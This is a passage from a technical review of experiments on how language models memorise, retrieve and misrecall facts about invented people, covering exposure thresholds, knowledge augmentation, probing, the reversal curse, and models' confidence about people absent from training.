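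Model size had a similarly sudden effect. When the share of biographies was fixed, models below a certain size learned almost none of them, while somewhat larger ones got more than 60% of the values right. Gu and colleagues found the same transitions in the loss, so a strict test that ignores partial knowledge can't fully explain them.

They explain the thresholds by where a bit of capacity lowers the loss most. If a fact comes up with frequency f, using one bit to store it lowers the average loss by about f bits. The model could instead use that bit to predict web text better, but this gain shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already captured the most useful patterns. If the loss on web text follows C + A·M^(−β), where M is capacity and A, β and C are constants, one more bit lowers it by Aβ·M^(−β−1). A model that minimizes its total loss will store the fact only if f is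 larger than that, so the frequency needed should fall in proportion to 1/M^(β+1).

Gu and colleagues tested this by varying how often 100 groups of invented people appeared in the training data and finding the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80%. They predicted an exponent of 1.283 from the loss on web text and measured 1.152. These are quite close, given that the theory assumes an ideal learner at the end of training. With the measured exponent, doubling a model's size lets it store facts that are about 2.2 times rarer.

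It also suggests why longer training helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models so much more. Their junk was random facts that each appeared less than once on average, so storing any of them helped very little, and with enough training the models could store the useful facts instead. Web text, however, contains many patterns that are more useful to a small model than a rare biography.

If frequency determines whether a model stores a fact, removing some people from the training data should help it learn the others. Gu and colleagues mixed 1.28 million biographies into web text for a 410-million-parameter model, which learned almost none of them even when they made up as much as 30% of the mix. When they kept a random quarter of the people, accuracy rose to 23.5%, and with 56.25% of them it reached 39.8%. At 62.5%, each biography was again too rare, and accuracy fell to near zero.

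### Where "taught but not retained" ends

In these experiments, the row "taught but not retained" covers people who appeared only during the plateau, people who appeared too few times after it, and people whose facts were too rare to compete with other text or exceeded the model's capacity. It also covers people whose facts the model stored but lost in later training, as can happen when it is fine-tuned on new people. A specific wrong answer about any of these people counts as an invention.

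The number of exposures alone can't identify these cases. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) measured the effect of exposure directly by dividing 20,000 invented people into nine groups, whose members each appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. They mixed the biographies into web text and trained a model of about 40 million parameters on a billion tokens. The model rarely learned facts it had seen eight times or fewer, and its recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures. The table compares these findings with the results above for models of similar size.

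| Experiment | Training text | Exposures per person | Values recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zucchet and colleagues, 83,000 people | Biographies only | About 25 | 98% |
| Zucchet and colleagues, 120,000 people outside the celebrity group | Biographies only | About 11 | About 50% |
| Lu and Zhang | 7% biographies, 1 billion tokens in all | About 10 to 100 | 20% to 80% |
| Gu and colleagues | 20% biographies, 512 billion tokens in all | About 3,000 | Near zero |

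Gu and colleagues' model had at least 30 times as many exposures to each person as Lu and Zhang's needed, but learned almost nothing. Its exposures were also much further apart, at 3,000 in 512 billion tokens, or one every 170 million, compared with 100 in a billion, or one every 10 million, for Lu and Zhang's. This lower frequency helps explain the gap but may not account for all of it, because the two experiments differ in other ways too.

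Using less precise arithmetic in training can increase the number of exposures a fact needs. When Lu and Zhang simulated 4-bit calculations instead of the usual 16-bit ones, the model needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, but its loss on web text rose by only about 2%. A developer watching only the overall loss could easily miss that the model had learned fewer rare facts.

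Experimenters therefore have to test for storage rather than infer it from the number of exposures. They can measure the attribute loss for each exposure group, with the true values and with shuffled ones. If the two losses don't differ, the group's errors probably belong in this row. In a group like the one with 11 exposures and 50% accuracy, the wrong answers are likely a mixture, because the model may have retained nothing about some values and partial information about others. If a group fails on new wording, the original sentences are worth trying too, since the model may reproduce some facts only in that form.

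## Why can a stored fact fail to come out?

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model that could complete the biographies of 100,000 invented people almost without error but failed most questions about them. Their experiment has three steps:

1. Pretrain the model on bioS single, with its one fixed-order biography per person.
2. Fine-tune it on six questions and answers about each of 50,000 people.
3. Ask it the same six questions about the other 50,000, whose biographies it saw in step 1.

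After step 1, the model predicted the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy, given the biography up to that point. Step 2 can teach a model the answers for the first 50,000 people almost perfectly, but in step 3 the model answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Most of these correct answers were birth dates, which it got right 33% of the time. It averaged about 5% on the other five facts, where guessing alone would give about 3%, mainly because so many companies have their headquarters in New York. A larger model with 682 million weights, trained with 1,350 exposures per person, also failed.

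The model recalls the birth date better because it comes first. When the model predicts it in training, only the person's name and a few words such as "was born on" come before it, so the name is all that identifies the person. By the time the model reaches the employer, it has also read the birth date, birth city, university and major. There are about 13.4 million combinations of birth date and birth city, so fewer than 1% of the 100,000 people share theirs with anyone else. A model can therefore ignore the name and predict the employer from the date and city with an equally low training loss. It may then fail to recall the employer when a question gives only the name.

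Coming first isn't enough to ensure recall, since the model still missed two-thirds of the birth dates. Each date had appeared in only one sentence, which was worded differently from the question.

### Rewording and reordering the biographies

If the fixed order and wording cause the failure, varying them should help. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the experiment with different forms of knowledge augmentation, keeping the model and the length of training the same.

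| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

The number of exposures per person was the same in every row, so the jump from 9.7% to 96.6% comes from the variety of the text. Allen-Zhu and Li also added French translations of the biographies, which raised accuracy to about 40%.

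Putting each biography's sentences in five different orders helped more than wording them five different ways in the same order. This makes sense if the model relies on whatever comes before a fact. Rewording still leaves the birth date and birth city ahead of the employer every time. With five random orders, the employer comes right after the name in at least one biography for about 60% of people, and in that biography the model has only the name to identify the person.

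Shuffling the facts in a single biography made results slightly worse. Each person's facts still appeared in only one order, so most still followed others that could identify the person, and the birth date no longer had its regular place after the name.

### Finding the employer in the model's activations

Allen-Zhu and Li use probes to look for facts in the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning on questions. In *position probing*, they give the frozen model a biography and stop just before each of its six facts. At each stop, they train a linear classifier to predict each fact from the last layer's activations. They also allow a very small adjustment to the input layer, because the task differs from next-token prediction. They train the classifier on half of the people and test it on the rest, so it can't succeed by memorizing answers.

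Anya Briar Forger works for Meta Platforms, and her biography in bioS single begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on". At this point in the biographies, a classifier can identify the employer for only about 2% of people, roughly what it would get by always guessing the most common employer. Accuracy stays about that low after the birth date, birth city and university. It reaches nearly 100% only after "She had a professional role at", just before the employer's name.

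The model can therefore produce "Meta Platforms" at the right place in the biography, but the classifier can't identify the employer when the model has seen little more than Anya's name. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the model has learned something like "the birthday is October 2, 1996, and the university is MIT, so the employer is Meta". With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier identified nearly every employer before the text had given any of the facts.

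Low accuracy at the name alone could mean that the model needs the earlier facts, or only that it needs words such as "had a professional role at" to identify which fact to supply. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, tested this with existing models that they trained on one biography for each of 10,000 invented people and then on questions. They gave a Llama model either the whole biography up to the person's job or just the name and the start of the job sentence, such as "Meghan Charles was involved in work as". A classifier identified the job from the short version only 48% as often as from the full one. The words that introduce a fact matter, but the model also relied heavily on the sentences before them.

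Another test by Allen-Zhu and Li shows how the order of the text creates these links. They grouped the six sentences into three pairs and shuffled the pairs, but always put the birth date before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the work city. Classifiers identified the second fact in a pair much more accurately once the first had appeared. For birth date and birth city, this link can only come from the order of the sentences, because the script chose the two facts independently.

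In *query probing*, the frozen model receives only a person's full name, without the biography, and a linear classifier is trained to predict the six facts from the activations at the end. Across the different forms of augmentation, the classifier's accuracy closely tracked the share of questions the model could answer after fine-tuning. These probes are simple, so a more complex one might detect facts that they miss. Allen-Zhu and Li tried letting the position probes make small changes to the model's attention layers as well, but accuracy didn't rise significantly.

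To test whether a model that reads in both directions is less sensitive to the order of the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a version of their model to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, as the older BERT model does. It could answer questions about birth dates and majors but did poorly on the other facts. They attribute this to links between neighboring words. When "Bellevue" is missing from "Bellevue, WA", for example, the state is a clue to the city, so the model has less need to connect the city with the person. The parts of a birth date give no clue to one another, and many majors are single words.

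### Facts learned by rote

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found that seeing a fact in a single wording can be enough for a model to answer questions about it. They trained existing models on invented facts, each written as a name, a meaningless marker and the answer. For example, one fact was "Gene Finley", the marker, and then "Cody Ross", the name of Finley's mother. Each type of fact had its own marker. A 1.5-billion-parameter model went through 100 facts of each type 20 times, always in this form.

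Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for one pass on ordinary questions about 50 of the 100 facts, using a single wording. The model then answered questions about the other 50 correctly 76% of the time, up from 36%. In one test with authors, a longer fine-tuning run on a single question and answer brought accuracy to about 75%. The method also worked with seven other models.

The result fits the explanation from the biographies. In Wu and colleagues' format, only the name and the marker come before the answer, so the model must connect the answer with the name. Fine-tuning then only has to teach it that a question about someone's mother calls for the same answer as the marker. The number of wordings matters less than whether the text lets the model predict the fact without using the name. However, these models had already learned English and question answering from ordinary text, which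 may have made fine-tuning easier than it was for Allen-Zhu and Li's models.

### Did fine-tuning erase the facts?

Fine-tuning on questions changes the model's weights, so it might overwrite facts from pretraining. The model would then have stored the employers of the 50,000 test people after step 1 but lost them in step 2. Allen-Zhu and Li checked this with low-rank fine-tuning, also called LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and adds a small correction to some of them:

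New weights = W + B × A

W is a table of pretrained weights, and only B and A change during fine-tuning. In the 124-million-parameter model, one such table in an attention layer has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so the correction has only 12,288 adjustable numbers. Low-rank fine-tuning gave only slightly better test accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning, and the 9.7% result comes from a low-rank run.

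This shows that the failure can happen without any change to the original weights, W. It doesn't fully rule out interference, because the model computes with the sum of W and the correction, and even a small correction can disrupt how the model uses W. The correction to the input layer, which turns tokens into numbers, was also fairly large, with about 6.5 million adjustable numbers at rank 128, or one for every six weights in that layer. It could change how the model represents people's names.

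The probes are stronger evidence, because Allen-Zhu and Li ran them on the pretrained model before training it on any questions. The classifier couldn't identify the employer from the name, so there was no readable link between the two for fine-tuning to erase.

Zhang and colleagues measured erasure directly by testing their models on the original biographies again after fine-tuning them on questions. Zhang and colleagues give the figures in a shorter conference version of their paper, which was not peer-reviewed:

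| Model | Biography facts completed before question training | Biography facts completed after question training | Questions answered about the test people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 98.7% | 97.2% | 35.9% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 99.8% | 88.7% | 10.5% |

Llama forgot almost nothing but still failed most of the questions. Pythia forgot more, and the average could understate the loss among the 5,000 test people. But even if all of its errors on the biographies were about those people, it would still have completed more than three-quarters of their facts. So forgetting can't explain why it answered only a tenth of the questions.

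A model can also lose the ability to answer questions about facts it still stores. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model to answer questions about 100,000 invented people and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new ones. Its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. When they briefly retrained it on questions about half of the first group, accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%. The retraining included no facts about that other half, so the model must have kept them.

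### How varied text about some people helps with others

Most real people have fewer than five differently worded biographies, but a few have many more. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by pretraining a model on biographies of two groups of 100,000 invented people. Each "celebrity" had five reworded and shuffled biographies, and each person in the other group had one shuffled biography. They fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities and tested it on the other group.

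With celebrities in the pretraining text, the model correctly answered 86.8% of the questions about people with one biography. Without them, it correctly answered 4.4%, although the other people's biographies were the same. With the more natural biographies written by Llama, adding celebrities raised accuracy from 10.0% to 76.3%. The benefit doesn't depend on fine-tuning with questions about celebrities, because fine-tuning with questions about half of the other people worked about as well.

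What matters about these celebrities is that the text about them is more varied, whereas those in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment simply appeared more often. Probes showed that adding celebrities made the model connect the other people's facts more directly with their names too. This is likely because the model learns a general way of storing biographies. To predict the shuffled celebrity biographies well, it has to link facts to names, and it then uses the same method for everyone.

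Allen-Zhu and Li think this strongly suggests that the same thing happens with real people, but their other tests give some reason for caution. When they replaced the celebrity biographies with Wikipedia and a collection of books, the model got better at English but still had trouble answering questions about the invented people. Wikipedia contains many biographies of real people, so varied biographies alone may not be enough. The celebrity biographies also helped less when the other people's biographies had a different format, such as a fixed order of sentences. So for someone with a single short profile on a company website, varied text about people with similar profiles may help most.

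### Mixing questions with biographies

Including questions from the start of training also makes facts easier to extract. In *mixed training*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model from scratch on everyone's biography together with questions and answers about half of the people. When they asked about the other half, the model answered 86.6% of the questions correctly, even though each person had only one biography in the standard order. With the biographies written by Llama, it answered 77.7% correctly.

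Questions made up four-fifths of the training text, and the model quickly learned the answers for the people in them first. Its predictions on those people's biographies then improved. It learned the other people's biographies later, followed by the answers to questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying for a test from past exam papers. A question about Anya's employer gives the model her name without her birthday or university, so it has to connect the answer with the name. It can then store facts from biographies in the same way.

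Accuracy was higher when questions made up more of the training text. The result therefore applies less directly to commercial models, whose pretraining text usually contains a much smaller share of questions. Allen-Zhu and Li note that the original Llama took only 2% of its training text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

Zhang and colleagues compared mixed training with two-stage training, in which the questions come after the biographies. The table shows how often their models correctly answered questions about people who were not in the training questions.

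| Fact, in biography order | Llama, two-stage | Llama, mixed | Pythia, two-stage | Pythia, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 57.3% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% | 17.2% | 61.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% | 7.5% | 58.3% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% | 6.6% | 57.0% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% | 3.1% | 35.2% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% | 19.7% | 24.2% |
| Average | 35.9% | 74.7% | 10.5% | 48.9% |

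After two-stage training, Llama did worse on facts that came later in the biography. Blood type was an exception, partly because a random guess among the eight types is right 12.5% of the time. Pythia had no special advantage on the birth date, so the effect of position wasn't equally strong in every model. Mixed training helped both models with every fact. But they completed the biographies only about as well as after the first stage of two-stage training, or slightly worse, so the improvement didn't come from storing more facts.

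To find out what had changed, Zhang and colleagues compared the activations in a late layer just before the model gave a fact in a biography with those just before it answered a question. They trained a classifier to read answers from the question activations, using people from the training questions. They then applied it to both kinds of activations for people who weren't in those questions. After two-stage training of the model, the classifier could read most facts from the biography activations but few from the question activations. After mixed training, it could read most facts from either.

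The lack of the biography's earlier sentences was a bigger obstacle than the wording of the question. When Zhang and colleagues cut the biography down to the name and the start of one sentence about the person's job, completing that sentence became about as hard as answering the question.

Zhang and colleagues trace the difference to how the two kinds of text change the model during training. In mixed training, a person's biography and the questions about that person pushed the activations in similar directions. In two-stage training, the directions agreed less, even after training on the questions began. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is partly circular, because they compared only a part of the activations chosen to differ more when the model gave wrong answers than when it gave right ones. The classifier results are more convincing because they don't depend on this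 choice. All of these results come from models with at most 4 billion parameters that learned the facts during fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

Training a model on both biographies and questions doesn't always make it share what it learns between the two. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained 35-million-parameter models on 15,000 invented people, with ten wordings of every fact in each format. A model trained only on biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts when completing a biography. When they added questions about the same people to the training data, biography recall fell to 18.8%, while accuracy on the questions was nearly 100%.

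Howe and Wingate think the two formats compete for the model's capacity. When they gave each format its own vocabulary, so that the model couldn't tell that the two shared words, biography recall rose to 51.5%. However, if the profiles were about as detailed as those in bioS, they would take up only 1% to 2% of the capacity that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for a model of this size. The model may have had enough room but failed to use it well. Either way, a model can learn the answer to a question without getting better at completing a biography that contains the same fact.

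Training a model to use a fact can also help more than teaching it the fact again. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) worked with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text. They selected 512 facts that the model could supply when prompted for them alone, but not when other text came first. Training it to supply these facts after such text raised its accuracy on a new wording to 93.4%, compared with 84.0% when they taught it the facts again. The test only required the model to prefer the right answer to one wrong alternative. It also covered the same facts as the training, so the result doesn't show that the skill carries over to other facts.

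### Recognizing a stored fact behind a wrong answer

Suppose the model from the first experiment answers that Anya works for Microsoft. Fine-tuning trained it to answer such questions with a company name, so it could give the same answer about a held-out person. But when given Anya's biography up to "She had a professional role at", it continues with "Meta Platforms". Her employer is in the weights, so the wrong answer is a misrecall. An answer that looks invented may therefore concern a fact that the model can reproduce in its original wording.

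The biography test gives the model Anya's birthday, birth city, university and major, which the question doesn't. The model may have linked those facts to Meta without storing anything about Anya herself. But it has also learned which birth date follows her name, and which facts come after that. If it can write out the biography from her name alone, it will reach her employer without further information. To check whether the model is using the name, an experimenter could put another person's name at the start of Anya's biography. If the model still continues with "Meta Platforms", it is relying on the other facts.

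Rephrasing the question would probably fail to bring out the stored fact, because every paraphrase of "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" still gives the model only her name and the kind of fact requested. Kim and colleagues' rephrasing test would therefore classify many of these misrecalls as confabulations, together with answers about people the model had never seen. With invented people, the experimenter can avoid this mistake by testing the model on the exact text it learned from.

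## What else makes a taught fact come out wrong?

In a companion study to their work on extraction, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person. The model could answer nearly every question that gave a name, such as Anya Briar Forger, and asked for a fact about that person. But it could answer almost none that gave the facts and asked for the name, such as who was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton.

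They wrote ten types of reversed question. Each gives some of a person's attributes, from the birth date alone to all six, and asks for either the first name or the full name. As in the extraction experiments, they trained models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Some questions are ambiguous. There are about 1.5 people for every possible birth date, so even a model with perfect knowledge would pick the intended person only about half the time when given just the date. But all six attributes together identify nearly everyone, and there are only 400 first names. Even when models were given all six attributes and asked only for the first name, their accuracy was close to zero.

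Knowledge augmentation didn't help, and neither did mixing the questions into pretraining or using larger models and more people. Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies so that some attributes came before the first mention of the name. Starting every sentence with the full name didn't work, even though the name then followed other facts about the person from the second sentence on. A likely reason is that the model can copy the name from the first sentence instead of working it out from the facts.

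In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in existing models that they fine-tuned on facts about invented celebrities. For 30 celebrities, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, to show the model that such sentences can be reversed.

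When the question followed the training order, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right description for 50.0% of the names and the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions. When the order was reversed, those figures were 0.1% and 0.0%. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) points out that each description fits only one person, so the questions weren't ambiguous.

Berglund and colleagues also checked for partial knowledge by comparing the probability of the right name with the probability of a random name. They found no significant difference in any of 12 runs across four model sizes, and in 11 of them the random name was slightly more likely on average. By this measure, training on "Daphne Barrington is the director" did not make the models any more likely to name her when given the film.

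The models could reverse a sentence when it was in the prompt, so they were able to make the inference. The cause seems to be next-token prediction. When the name comes first, training adjusts the weights to predict the description from the name, but not the name from the description. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes an earlier proof of this for a simplified one-layer model, in which training strengthens the weight from a sentence's first term to its second but not the reverse.

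The same problem may affect facts about real people. In 2023, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When Berglund and colleagues gave it the 1,573 parents it had identified and asked for the child, it named the child for only 33% of them, even with ten attempts at each. The researchers couldn't inspect GPT-4's training text, so they treat this result as tentative.

### Training in both directions

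Later work showed that the failure depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps, compared with 0% for Llama. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text and on the same text in reverse word order, keeping names intact. These models did much better on reversed questions.

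Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied what such training changes inside the model. They showed models most facts in both directions, then tested them on facts the models had seen in only one direction. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy was still near zero on all four data sets. They compared this with a model that fills in gaps using the text on both sides. They also compared it with a next-token model that saw each sentence first with a gap and then in full, so that it sometimes had to supply the name after reading the description.

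| Data set | Gap-filling model | Next-token model with gap exercises | Either model, if the name is never the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts, trained from scratch | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the last two rows, the gap-filling model was BERT and the other was the much larger and newer Gemma 3, so training method alone doesn't explain the difference between them. The last column is more informative because it shows that reading text in both directions doesn't help unless the model also has to predict the name.

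Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' activations for a fact and its reverse. The two sets of activations were far apart, and a linear classifier couldn't distinguish pairs made of a fact and its reverse from certain pairs of different facts. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, although a linear classifier could miss a more complex connection.

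This makes a wrong answer to a reversed question hard to label. If a model can name Daphne's film, its weights contain the pairing, and an experimenter could find the director by asking about every celebrity. On that view, naming someone else as the director is a misrecall. But if each direction needs its own entry, the model never stored the one needed to answer the question, and the wrong name is closer to an invention. Either way, more paraphrases in the original order are unlikely to help.

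### Using part of a fact

Order also matters within a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model may give Anya's full birth date correctly but fail when asked only for the year, which always came after the month and day in training. Similarly, a model trained on biographies that listed facts in a fixed order could name a person's employer and then the work city, but did much worse when it had to give the city first.

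Models also often failed to draw simple conclusions from facts they could produce. After training on 10,000 people, a model correctly answered whether someone was born in an even-numbered month 75.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If it stated the month first, accuracy rose to 94.2%. When the task was to pick which of two people had the "luckier" major, according to a ranking the experimenters made up, accuracy was 53.9% even after training on 50,000 people, and 99.6% if the model first stated both majors. These errors are misrecalls in a broad sense, because the model has the fact but doesn't use it correctly.

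Writing out intermediate steps is less useful for reversed questions, because the first step is to recall the missing name. It can work if the text gives the model another way to reach the answer. For example, GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by stating the verse number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. This works because many online copies put verse numbers both before and after the verse text.

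### Recognizing a fact without producing it

A model may recognize a fact before it can produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight existing models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 invented facts in areas such as medicine and politics. One was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models saw ten paraphrases of each fact, but none of the three kinds of test question:

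- **Generation:** What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?
- **Verification:** Is Hoibalbali the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?
- **Corrupted verification:** the same kind of question with a wrong pairing, such as Hoibalbali and malaria, which the model should reject.

Davidson and colleagues use corrupted questions to detect models that accept every pairing. They average the accuracy on right and wrong pairings, so such a model scores 50%. They also ask both whether each answer is correct and whether it is incorrect, so a model can't do well by always answering "true".

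In every model, verification improved before generation, so for a while a model could verify facts well above chance but produce almost none of them. The gap usually closed with more training, and sooner in larger models, but the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 Mini still had a gap at the end of training. The gap didn't show in the training loss, which could fall steadily throughout. Verification also declined less than generation when the models later trained on unrelated facts.

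A model that recognizes a fact but can't state it may have stored only part of it, with no failure of retrieval. Verification requires much less information than generation. Suppose again that a model has stored only the month of Anya's birthday. If it accepts any October date, it will accept her real birthday and reject about 11 out of 12 random alternatives, for an average accuracy of 96%. But if asked for the date itself, it will be right only once in 5,600 tries.

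The corrupted questions may also be too easy. Davidson and colleagues paired invented answers with real subjects because they felt there is no clear answer to whether an imaginary drug cures an imaginary disease. A model might then reject Hoibalbali for malaria because it knows how malaria is treated, yet accept it for any invented disease. Biographies allow a stricter test because Anya has only one employer, so a model that knows who employs her should reject every other company in the data set.

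Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap for real facts. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score about 50% of the time, but accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Someone who suspects a model has misremembered a fact may therefore learn more by offering it several possible answers than by asking again.

### Two answers for one person

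Sometimes the training text gives two answers. When Davidson and colleagues taught their models a fact and then continued training with a new answer in every sentence, the models switched to producing the new answer. But they still accepted the old one, probably because nothing in the new text indicated that it was wrong.

Pham and colleagues studied contradictions within a single training run. They used the 1,000 people in SynWikiBio who have two conflicting biographies. For example, Niels Cavalli attended the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. Given the start of a person's biography, each of four models produced the value from the second biography for between 486 and 503 of the 1,000 people.

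To see where the competing values appear, Pham and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. They compared a model trained on the contradictory biographies with one trained on a single biography per person. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both models put steadily more probability on one answer until about layer 40. After that, the probability became even more concentrated in the model trained without contradictions, but spread to competing answers in the other. The other three models also showed the conflict in their last few layers. The logit lens is less reliable in early layers, though, so the values may have been competing earlier in a form the method couldn't detect.

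Pham and colleagues then tried to change the answer from the second value to the first. In one test, they replaced the attention output of a single layer with that of the model trained without contradictions. In the other, they picked the 30 attention heads (the separate units that make up each attention layer) that contributed most to the first value and amplified their output fivefold. They repeated both tests with contradictory statements about real subjects.

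| Model | One layer replaced, invented people | One layer replaced, real subjects | 30 heads amplified, invented people | 30 heads amplified, real subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 61.9% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| OPT, 2.7 billion parameters | 66.5% | 30.3% | 99.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 58.6% | 27.4% | 83.9% | 48.3% |

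The percentages show how often the answer changed to the first value. Replacing a layer doesn't prove that the model had stored that value, because the new activations come from a model that has learned it. Switching off heads that support the second value is a better test because it adds no outside information. The answer then changed to the first value in 42% to 65% of cases, and in 67% to 99% when Pham and colleagues left alone the heads that supported both values. With 25 universities and 32 companies to choose from, chance would rarely produce the right one. So the model had stored both values for many of the people, and its answer depended on which signal was stronger.

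An answer from either biography correctly recalls something in the training text. If an experimenter uses only the first biography as the answer key, about half of the answers will look like errors, although the model neither misremembered nor invented a fact. The lower success rates with real subjects suggest that contradictions on the web are harder to resolve, since the competing values may appear in many other places.

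### Tracing a wrong value to another person

Suppose a model outputs that Anya studied Music, when she studied Communications. It may have picked a major at random, or it may have confused her with someone who studied Music. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, because with 100 majors and 100,000 people, any wrong major is the correct one for about 1,000 other people.

Looking only at people with similar names doesn't help much. In bioS, about 600 people share Anya's first, middle or last name. The table shows the probability that a wrong value picked at random would belong to at least one of them.

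| Attribute | People with each value | Chance of matching someone who shares one of Anya's names |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| Birth city | 500 | 95% |
| Employer | 380 | 90% |
| University | 333 | 86% |
| Birth date | 1.5 | 0.9% |

Only the birth date is useful for estimating how many errors are mix-ups between similar names. If 10% of the wrong birth dates belonged to people who share a name with the person asked about, compared with the 0.9% expected by chance, about 9% of the errors would probably be such mix-ups. SynWikiBio's lists of universities and companies are so short that they suit this test no better than the majors in bioS.

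Values unique to each person, such as random ten-digit membership numbers, would give a clearer answer. With 100,000 people and 10 billion possible numbers, a made-up number would match somebody's only once in 100,000 tries, so a wrong number that belongs to another person almost certainly came from the training text. This still wouldn't prove the model confused the two people, because it might have learned a list of numbers and produced one regardless of the name. If the wrong numbers belonged to people with similar names more often than chance predicts, confusion would be the better explanation.

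Whether a wrong answer is misrecall or invention depends on whether the model has stored Anya's own number, so knowing the source of the value wouldn't be enough to tell them apart. If the model has stored nothing about her and gives another Forger's number, it has invented the answer from a real memory of someone else.

Some existing experiments have suitable data. In Berglund and colleagues' study, each name and description belongs to one celebrity, so a wrong answer that repeats one can be traced. But their two measures, exact matches and the probability of the right name, don't show which wrong names the models gave. In another experiment, they trained models on instructions that stated an answer and then the question it was for, and then asked the questions. The models were right less than 7% of the time, and Berglund and colleagues suggest that even these successes came from reusing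 answers from training that happened to suit the question.

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the invented facts had spread to real subjects by asking about them and counting how often the models gave an invented answer. Accuracy on these questions stayed close to its level before training, so this had rarely happened. The same count for questions about other invented subjects would show how often the models mixed up the facts they had just learned.

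## What does a model say about people it never met?

Any specific answer a model gives about a held-out person is an invention, but the model can assign it more or less probability. An ideal model's attribute loss on these people would exactly equal the no-knowledge baseline.

With 100 equally common majors, the ideal model gives each one a probability of 1%, and its loss is ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Now suppose that a model puts 60% on one arbitrary major and divides the other 40% evenly among the remaining 99, which get about 0.4% each. The favored major is right for one held-out person in 100, so the average loss is:

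0.01 × (−ln 0.6) + 0.99 × (−ln 0.00404) = 5.46 nats

The model saves 4.1 nats on the one lucky guess but pays an extra 0.9 nats on each of the other 99 people. The cost rises steeply with confidence:

| Probability on one arbitrary major | Average loss on held-out people |
|---|---|
| 1% (the ideal model) | 4.61 nats |
| 20% | 4.79 nats |
| 60% | 5.46 nats |
| 90% | 6.83 nats |
| 99% | 9.11 nats |

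Accuracy would not show any of this, because every model in the table gives the right major for 1% of people. A loss clearly below the baseline would suggest that facts had leaked or that the names give clues to the attributes.

### Confidence arrives with knowledge

Zucchet and colleagues ran this test throughout training on 16,000 held-out people. Shortly after the plateau ended, as the model began to learn about the people in its training text, its loss on the held-out people rose above the baseline. They suggest that these inventions may accompany accurate recall in current models.

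Their account of the plateau suggests why the two would appear together. Once the model has learned to look up stored facts by name, it handles a held-out name the same way and produces a specific answer. Training never corrects these answers because the held-out names never appear in the training text.

A model can have a high loss without favoring a single answer. If it spread 99% of its probability evenly over ten majors and 1% evenly over the other 90, its loss on held-out people would be about 8.4 nats, although every major got less than 10%. Such a model would be overconfident about which majors to rule out. Zucchet and colleagues therefore also measured the probability of the most likely token and the entropy, which is higher when probability is more spread out.

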